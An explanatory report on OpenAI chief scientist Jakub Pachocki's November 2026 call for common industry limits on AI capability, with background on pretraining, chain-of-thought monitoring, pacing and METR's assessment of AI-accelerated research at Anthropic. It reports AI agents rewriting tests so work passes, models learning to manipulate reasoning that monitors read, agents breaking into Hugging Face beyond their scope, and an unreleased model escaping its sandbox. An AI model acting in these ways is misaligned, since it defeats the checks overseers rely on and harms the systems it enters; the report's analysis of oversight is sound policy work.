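# The November 2026 context of OpenAI's call for industry limits on AI development

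## The call for limits and the ideas needed to follow it

On Sunday 22 November 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published on its website *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He asked the companies that build the most capable AI models to agree on "common limits" to how capable those models may become, and to promise not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. An industry standard would specify a first limit and the milestone that developers must reach before going beyond it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Pachocki did not say where the first limit should lie or when it should take effect, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He preferred to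 measure capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly backed him.

Pachocki helped to build the kind of system he now wants to limit. He shapes OpenAI's long-term research direction and had a large part in developing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for a 'Stopping Point' on AI*. Pachocki's earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), describes a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that training models to reason this way would scale. He spent that night at the office with a colleague, wondering how to alert people that machines might become smarter than them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, one of its earlier models, he told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow" and that they should expect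 much larger improvements, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. This remark is consistent with his call for limits, since someone who expects very large gains soon has a reason to want limits in place first.

### How companies make a language model

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a 1,500-word article has roughly 2,000 tokens. According to the same page, "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front of it can become different tokens. Models also differ in how they divide text, so a per-token score for one company's model may cover a longer or shorter stretch of text than one for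 another's. This matters a good deal if the companies mean to compare such scores.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, and at each point in it the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a low probability after the first three words, training slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to raise that probability. It then does the same for an immense number of other tokens. To predict well, the model has to absorb many facts, though nobody enters them by hand. For example, the last word of "The capital of Hungary is Budapest" is hard to predict for a model that has not learned the fact. Pachocki thinks most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence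 this process produces, and he describes the process as simpler than ordinary software design but harder to interpret.

A model fresh from pretraining does little more than continue text. Given a question about the capital of Hungary, it may continue with a question about the capital of Romania, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Post-training turns it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision). Developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. A simple program can score attempts at mathematics problems with known answers. In Raschka's summary, post-training lets the model access the knowledge it gained in pretraining.

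The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, in the scores that Pachocki published. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. He also relays a concern that the scores may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens during those years. But if he is even roughly right, a limit on pretraining alone, set just above GPT-4, would have allowed GPT-5.2. Pachocki's wording allows for limits that also account for post-training, since he asked for them to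 be based on perplexity "and other measurements".

### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading these steps, often with the help of a second AI model, to detect unwanted aims or behaviour. Suppose a company tells an agent to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the agent instead rewrites the tests so that anything passes. The test results wouldn't reveal this, but an engineer who reads the chain of thought may find the agent reasoning that changing the tests would be easier than repairing the program.

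*RSI真的来了！*, a Chinese account of the September essay from 华尔街见闻, gives Pachocki's explanation of why a model would put such a thing in writing. Much of a model's ability depends on the reasoning steps it writes out. If developers reward only the outcome, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in those steps. The method therefore depends on developers not penalising what appears in the reasoning, since doing so risks training the model to conceal it.

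Pachocki no longer thinks this will hold up well. He described the reliability of chain-of-thought monitoring as "progressively diminishing", according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (2026). One reason is that the reasoning now blends with conversation, which the company does have to supervise. Another is that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. This explains why, in November, he gave a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a milestone that would justify going past a first limit.

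### Recursive self-improvement and pacing

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, so that each improvement helps produce the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said its agents were doing about three days of work for every day its human researchers did, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. That would be roughly three-quarters of the combined total. The figure is the company's own, and days of work are a poor measure of progress because extra workers help less if experiments have to wait for computer chips. Still, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, described the same process across the industry that month. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the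 summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

This worries people who work on safety because the time available for safety investigations could shrink with each generation of models. If a new generation takes twelve months to build, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a third, the first three intervals are twelve months, eight months, and a little over five. A six-month safety investigation would fit easily into the first interval but not into the third. Reuters reported that Pachocki expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods, perhaps as soon as 2027, and fears that progress could then outpace monitoring and safety work.

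The proposed remedy is pacing, which means deliberately slowing or staging the development of the most capable models, usually by agreement among companies or governments. Amodei says companies should take enough time to align their models (make the models' aims match what people intend) and build safeguards, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. He says this does not mean halting training. A company can also slow its own development without an agreement. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

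Common limits are a form of pacing that ties the slowdown to capability and to a safety result. A company that reached the capability ceiling would wait there until the safety milestone was met, whether that took a month or several years.

### Why a company may hesitate to slow down alone

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, have equally good models and split a market worth 100 equally. Each can keep building or pause for a year to develop better monitoring. If only one pauses, many of its customers leave for the rival's newer model. The numbers below are invented and represent only income.

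| | B carries on | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **A carries on** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 80, B gets 20 |
| **A pauses** | A gets 20, B gets 80 | A gets 50, B gets 50 |

If A pauses alone, its income falls from 50 to 20, and the world is hardly safer because B builds the more powerful model anyway. A earns more by carrying on, whether B carries on too (50 rather than 20) or pauses (80 rather than 50). The same is true for B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both carry on, even though a joint pause would have put neither at a disadvantage to the other and would have given both better monitoring.

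The incentives change if the companies care enough about safety. If each values the safety gained from a joint pause at 40, pausing together is worth 90 to A, more than the 80 it could get by carrying on while B pauses. A company would still lose by pausing alone. Neither company now wants to cheat, but each lacks confidence that the other will stop.

Pachocki's account resembles this second version. He told *MIT Technology Review* that the companies genuinely want to slow down, but that any company doing so alone risks handing control of the technology to whoever does not, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026). If the companies do want to slow down, a limit that everyone can check might be most of what the industry needs. But if they value safety at less than 30 in the example's terms, each will be tempted to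 break the agreement, and a shared measure will not prevent that without some kind of enforcement.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 30 November that a September pause in training and evaluating the company's top models came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. When Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores, he acknowledged a smaller competitive disadvantage, since the scores give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands.

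A company can still hold back by itself. Stanciuc noted that Altman has argued that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary that shares its title with Pachocki's September essay, Mowshowitz (2026) read Pachocki as claiming both that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own where necessary and that it cannot do the job on its own. A real agreement would also be harder to reach than one between A and B, because there are more than two companies and they answer to different governments. Amodei thinks that coordinated pacing could gain time without loss of commercial advantage, but he warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

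### The dates

Pachocki's essay followed several other events in quick succession:

- **6 September:** Pachocki publishes *An Alien Mind*, in which he calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.
- **5 November:** METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, publishes an assessment of how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic.
- **10 November:** Anthropic states in a securities filing that it has met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress.
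- **16 November:** California sues OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards.
- **19 November:** Anthropic's shares begin trading on the stock market.
- **20 November:** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, releases a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude.
- **22 November:** Pachocki publishes *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

In November, Amodei also published a sequel to his September essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. He doesn't give the exact day it was published.

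The order of events in the list does not show that one caused another, even though four of the events between the two essays concern OpenAI's main rival. The proof was released on a Friday and the essay calling for common limits was published that Sunday, but the proof may not have prompted the essay, since Pachocki had been warning about the pace of development since at least September. This leaves open why he called for limits when he did, eleven weeks after *An Alien Mind*, and why researchers and rival companies responded with warm thanks for the figures but a good deal of doubt about the yardstick.

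## Before November: AI companies begin to call for slower development

In July 2026, four months before he proposed common limits, Pachocki publicly called for slower development by signing an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to pace AI development, as Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. The signatories wanted support for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would need, according to a passage quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They evidently did not think those tools existed yet. The group defines pacing as controlling when developers may build AIs above a specified level of capability, which is close to what Pachocki proposed in November.

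### Pachocki's argument in September

In *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on Sunday 6 September, Pachocki starts with how poorly developers understand the AI they make. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step using an enormous amount of computing power, then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain, finding small mechanisms without being able to describe the whole. Large training runs are experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Current methods also improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones, which makes a model's overall capability difficult to judge. An AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, even if it does not match them at everything.

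Pachocki uses "goal alignment" to mean that a model tries to work out what a person wants and to accomplish the goal they set. "Value alignment" means that a model holds to a set of principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when someone is trying to lead it astray. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, and that the main difficulty is generalisation. Developers can reward good behaviour only in the situations that come up in training, and more capable models work in situations increasingly unlike those. He also wants models to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them, which is hard to test because a test is itself a form of supervision.

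One common method uses reinforcement learning to teach models good behaviour. A second AI compares the model's actions with a written specification, and training rewards the actions that fit it. Pachocki says this works very well on average but is brittle in situations that training did not cover. He cites the case in which agents from OpenAI, his own company, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that were out of scope and against the spirit of their training, apparently because they had learned the rule without the principle behind it.

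Developers can also try to get good behaviour from pretraining, for instance by adding texts written to encourage it. But if they then train the model on very hard objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, using respectable-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks recent security incidents with another company's model were probably an example of this.

Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released three days earlier, significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and he does not claim that alignment is impossible. But he says nobody has a satisfactory theory of when a model's values will carry over to a new situation, and nobody is likely to have one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore have to check this by observation, and he thinks the methods for checking are arguably more important at present than the alignment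 methods themselves.

That is why the weakening of chain-of-thought monitoring worries him so much. Besides the blending of reasoning with conversation and models' growing skill at manipulating their own reasoning, Pachocki cites better pretraining, which makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. Monitoring the chain of thought reveals nothing about a problem that the model solves without one. This point about pretraining is the closest link between the September essay and the November one. Perplexity is a measure of pretraining, so as it falls, today's monitors probably miss more of a model's ability. Pachocki did not mention perplexity in September, but a limit on it until someone builds a better monitor follows quite naturally from what he wrote.

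Pachocki thinks the problem may be solvable. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look presentable. Pachocki now hopes to combine reading a model's reasoning with monitors that have direct access to the activity inside its network. Until something like this works, he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

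Internal results gave Pachocki a "strong expectation" that the recent speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023, with AI increasingly driving its own development. He says OpenAI aims its research at recursive self-improvement because that is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he doubts that researchers should collectively speed up the field. OpenAI gave up other work to pursue this goal. Pachocki believed the company could have made its models better at mathematical research, but it did not prioritize this. Anthropic released its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis less than eleven weeks later.

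He thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence. Other people's AI will attack computer systems and may help to engineer pathogens, and defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to respond. He accepts this argument but does not think it justifies racing ahead at all costs. He does not explain how to weigh the need for defence against the need for restraint, which is difficult because limiting the most capable models would also limit the defences that depend on them.

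Pachocki proposed combining better alignment work with a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards each company requires of itself for dangerous capabilities. Pachocki wanted such rules to become "widely mandated safety bars", enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared bars existed. Altman reposted the essay and called it important. Most of the November position was therefore public by early September, with the chief executive's approval, though Pachocki had not yet given a figure for capability.

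### The figures that OpenAI published the same day

On the same Sunday, OpenAI published the measurements of its own research behind the figure of about three days of agent work for each human day, a ratio Constantin gives as exactly 3.1. She also reports that the median researcher had made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 worth a day. According to Fortune (2026), several teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with problems because agents now did much of that work.

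Other figures in the post show how much the agents still relied on people. Fortune reports that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the work researchers handed over. OpenAI stressed that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. So the ratio of 3.1 describes a large volume of work delegated to agents under human direction. This is some way short of an AI that improves itself, though it's easy to see why Pachocki thought the company was heading there.

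Constantin thought the case for a slowdown had arrived "with the numbers against it", and that the warning seemed odd coming from the head of research at the company shipping fastest. Mowshowitz praised the essay but objected that if OpenAI can choose which abilities to develop, as Pachocki says it can, it has been choosing the ones that lead to recursive self-improvement. He said he would prefer AI that is worse at improving itself and better at mathematics or medical research. He conceded that competition pushes companies the other way, and that an automated alignment researcher looks very similar to an AI that can improve itself.

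The accusation of inconsistency is weaker than it looks, because someone can share Pachocki's concerns and still work at a company like OpenAI if they think every company is moving too fast but stopping alone would achieve little. The figures also support his warning, and OpenAI thinks publishing such measurements should eventually be mandatory. Mowshowitz's complaint is harder to answer, because a company can change its research priorities without waiting for an agreement, even if it falls behind its competitors as a result.

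### What Amodei asked for

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. An Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns days before, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei said he wrote because of the acceleration since the summer and the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in did little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents, with no better aims, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He concluded that every leading AI company should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

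Amodei had thought that slowing down made little sense when others proposed it in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the behaviour that researchers need to study. He believed that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

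His plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each leading company would give a team from an outside body such as METR ongoing access of the kind employees have. The team would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models during and after training. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and called on governments to require it of competitors. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

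Embedded evaluators would address the mistrust between companies A and B in the earlier example, since each could learn from the evaluators inside the other whether it had really paused. But evaluators can only verify a specific promise, and a limit on the rate of progress requires a way to measure it. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that the question of how to measure the pace had been open since Amodei's essay, until Pachocki suggested perplexity.

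The two men also asked for different kinds of limit. If every company may improve its models only so much each year, the current leader will tend to stay ahead. Under a ceiling, the leader has to wait after reaching it, so other companies can catch up. Neither man described his proposal as a way to gain on the other, and both may well have been sincere, but readers in November could easily see which company each design favored.

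The heads of some of the largest AI companies quickly joined the call, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, were among those who responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei could still be right about the danger, but his company's position is a good reason to want someone else to set the limits.

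### Altman at Dreamforce

On Tuesday 15 September, Altman spoke at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. He said that some AI companies could gain too much influence over the economy and what people think, and that the world was "right to be afraid of this", as Constantin (2026) reported in *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*. He named a "loss of control accident" as the other great danger, and called the Hugging Face break-in the worst accident OpenAI had seen.

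Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, asked Altman what had caused the alarm of the previous few days. Altman answered that models had advanced further and faster than people expected, and that they could now solve Millennium Prize problems, a group of seven mathematical problems that includes the Riemann Hypothesis. OpenAI's leaders were thus already treating mathematical results as a sign of how fast AI was moving two months before Anthropic released its proof in November.

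At Dreamforce, Altman argued that a company's safety should not depend on its rivals' conduct, and that it was dangerous for a company to say it would slow down only if its competitors did. This is according to 虎嗅网's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese account of the event, which treats his position as contradictory because he had just endorsed Amodei's call for coordination. LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) went further, reporting that the industry's leaders had rejected a slowdown and preferred to regulate themselves, with only Amodei slightly open to one. A kinder reading of Altman's position is that a company can hold itself to a minimum standard whatever others do and still want an agreement that goes beyond it, which is roughly what Pachocki had written nine days earlier. But Altman's principle also suits a company that would rather not have binding rules, and nothing he said in San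 Francisco committed OpenAI to any.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a general slowdown. He treats safety as an engineering matter. In his view, a company that doubts its system should delay the release, and existing product liability law and the market can deal with defective products. Nvidia sells the chips on which AI companies train their models, so it has an interest in their continuing. Amodei argued that slowing down need not cost much, because businesses had so far captured only 5 to 10 per cent of the value existing models could give them. 虎嗅网 reports, secondhand, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been talking privately for weeks and had begun to discuss a permanent safety body for the industry, which would be a natural place to agree on common limits.

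### The White House Accord

Two weeks after Dreamforce, on 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.) The signatories were Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Altman did not sign it himself, though he later cited it. Companies that train and deploy the most capable models agreed to set up four layers of control:

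1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

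The companies also promised to meet regularly to set AI safety standards. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), writing for the Center for AI Safety, also described the commitments as voluntary.

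The outside auditor somewhat resembles Amodei's embedded evaluator, and the regular meetings gave the companies an official reason to discuss standards together. However, none of the four layers would stop a company whose controls work from immediately training a far more capable model. Huang, who had argued against an industry-wide slowdown two weeks earlier, was therefore able to sign without changing his mind.

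Amodei's hope for an understanding between democratic and authoritarian governments met with less success. By 2 October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with its president, Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### What was missing at the end of October

At the end of October, an evaluator based inside an AI company could have checked many things, including whether the company followed its own safety rules and whether its monitoring worked. But the evaluator could not have determined whether the company was developing its models too fast, because the industry had no agreed measure of capability or of how quickly it was increasing. OpenAI's agent workdays would not have provided one, because they count how much labour a company hands to its agents, and a company could keep the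 count low while its models became far more capable.

There was no common threshold either. OpenAI and Anthropic each had thresholds in their own safety policies, but each could rewrite its own policy. Pachocki had asked for shared safety bars without saying what a model or a monitor would have to do to pass one. Amodei had asked for limits on the rate of progress but had not specified a unit for them.

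No one could enforce a limit either. Pachocki had suggested auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and Amodei had said some forms of coordination would need government support, but the president had told the companies to police themselves and refused to work with China. A threshold needed the consent of rival companies, and enforcement probably needed a government as well, but one company could propose a measure and publish its own scores without anyone's permission.

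## 5 to 10 November: a report that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluator, study the scores from its existing index of how capable its models were. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and went through internal records of benchmark results (scores on standard sets of test tasks), computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Its main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.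 METR thought AI was responsible for most of the speed-up.

METR called its access to Anthropic's data "unprecedented", Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's scores for those models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

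### How METR arrived at a doubling

The public part of the estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of unofficial notes on an Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes about a model's testing), describes the method, item response theory, which examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, and puts both on the same scale. A model doesn't have to take every benchmark, since a good score on a few hard ones is enough to place it. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

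To look for acceleration, the analyst plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a break. The speed-up is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. METR also included unreleased models, dating each from when most Anthropic employees could use it. After October 2025 the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong who redrew the graph several ways, reports that the later line climbs 29 points a year. The earlier line must therefore have climbed about 15 points a year.

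METR gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that ratio, but Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of scale matters more. Points on the index have no natural size, so the analyst must assume how difficulty is spread across tasks. The more that assumption stretches the top of the scale, the faster recent progress looks. METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

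METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also drew on evidence that it could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Dividing twelve months by each figure gives the time Anthropic would now need for a year's worth of its old progress:

| Pace compared with before | Time for a year of old progress | What the figure is |
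|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 9.2 months | Low figure that would not have surprised METR |
| 1.4 times | 8.6 months | Result with models from all developers included |
| 1.9 times | 6.3 months | Main result from Anthropic's index |
| 2 times | 6 months | METR's overall judgement |
| 3 times | 4 months | High figure that would not have surprised METR |

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

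The acceleration might also have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's largest family of models, Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that hard to defend because they stay on the steeper trend line. However, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well. At that rate, a year of old progress takes a little over seven months, which is still a large acceleration but some way short of a doubling.

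### What became twice as fast

In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026), Fortune reported that the pace of AI research and development at Anthropic had doubled, and that the true figure could be anywhere from a 30 per cent speed-up to a tripling. The numbers are right, but the description is loose. METR estimated how fast the models were improving, and only on tasks with a clear specification and a result that a program or a language model can grade, such as making software run faster while it still passes its tests. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. Kahn's "anywhere from" also implies firm limits, whereas METR said only that neither figure would have surprised it.

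Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the pace of research could have risen by much more than the pace of improvement. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. In her account, a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, which means researchers are improving their methods three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

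Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter about equally, so that progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective labour. She raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner. She calls the figure very uncertain. It depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter about equally, and a smaller increase would be enough if labour mattered more.

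Anthropic's employees gave a similar number in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because staff had voted with emoji. Brinsa correctly objects that feeling twelve times more productive doesn't mean the company's models improve twelve times faster, and Cotra's calculation shows how both figures could be roughly right.

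The amount of code supports a similar conclusion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), speaking for himself, not METR, accepted that eight times the code isn't eight times the research. But he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

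### Why METR credits AI

METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster. It judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it thought that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80 per cent. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

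In the published interviews, one researcher said that setting up a test of a single idea could once take a day or two, so colleagues skipped some experiments, and that they now test many more ideas with AI's help. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI. The 80 per cent figure is METR's subjective estimate. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI sustains the present pace, among other things.

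The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has another explanation, which is that Anthropic may only have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year or so after OpenAI did. After METR's report appeared, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments, pointed to an earlier acceleration in the public version of the index. The best scores in the industry began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. The scores of Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but began rising about twice as fast in late 2025.

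This fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025, and it offers a third explanation for the lower figure across all developers. It doesn't refute METR's claim about 2026. But nostalgebraist describes OpenAI's progress as roughly steady at the faster rate after 2024, so a lasting acceleration can be explained without AI speeding up the research. METR may have had good evidence to tell the two causes apart, but the public cannot check it, so the acceleration is better established than its cause.

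### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing the evidence might therefore not have settled the question, but it would have let other people try to interpret it.

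Kahn gives two examples of the restrictions. METR could not publish Anthropic's assessment of how much progress came from fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs rather than better training methods. Anthropic also did not let METR assess how the company divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Kahn writes that AI safety experts were roundly critical.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on X. According to Brinsa, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and admitted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

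McCandlish's argument is reasonable for details of training methods, since someone who wants the whole industry to slow down would not want to publish instructions for speeding up. It is less convincing for how the company divides computing power between capability and safety. Rivals would probably learn little about training from that information, and the public would learn a good deal about the company's priorities. Congress could also see the evidence without competitors seeing it. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation at all, but he endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

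### The August report and the threshold

METR published a second document on 5 November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review concerns Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it. A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

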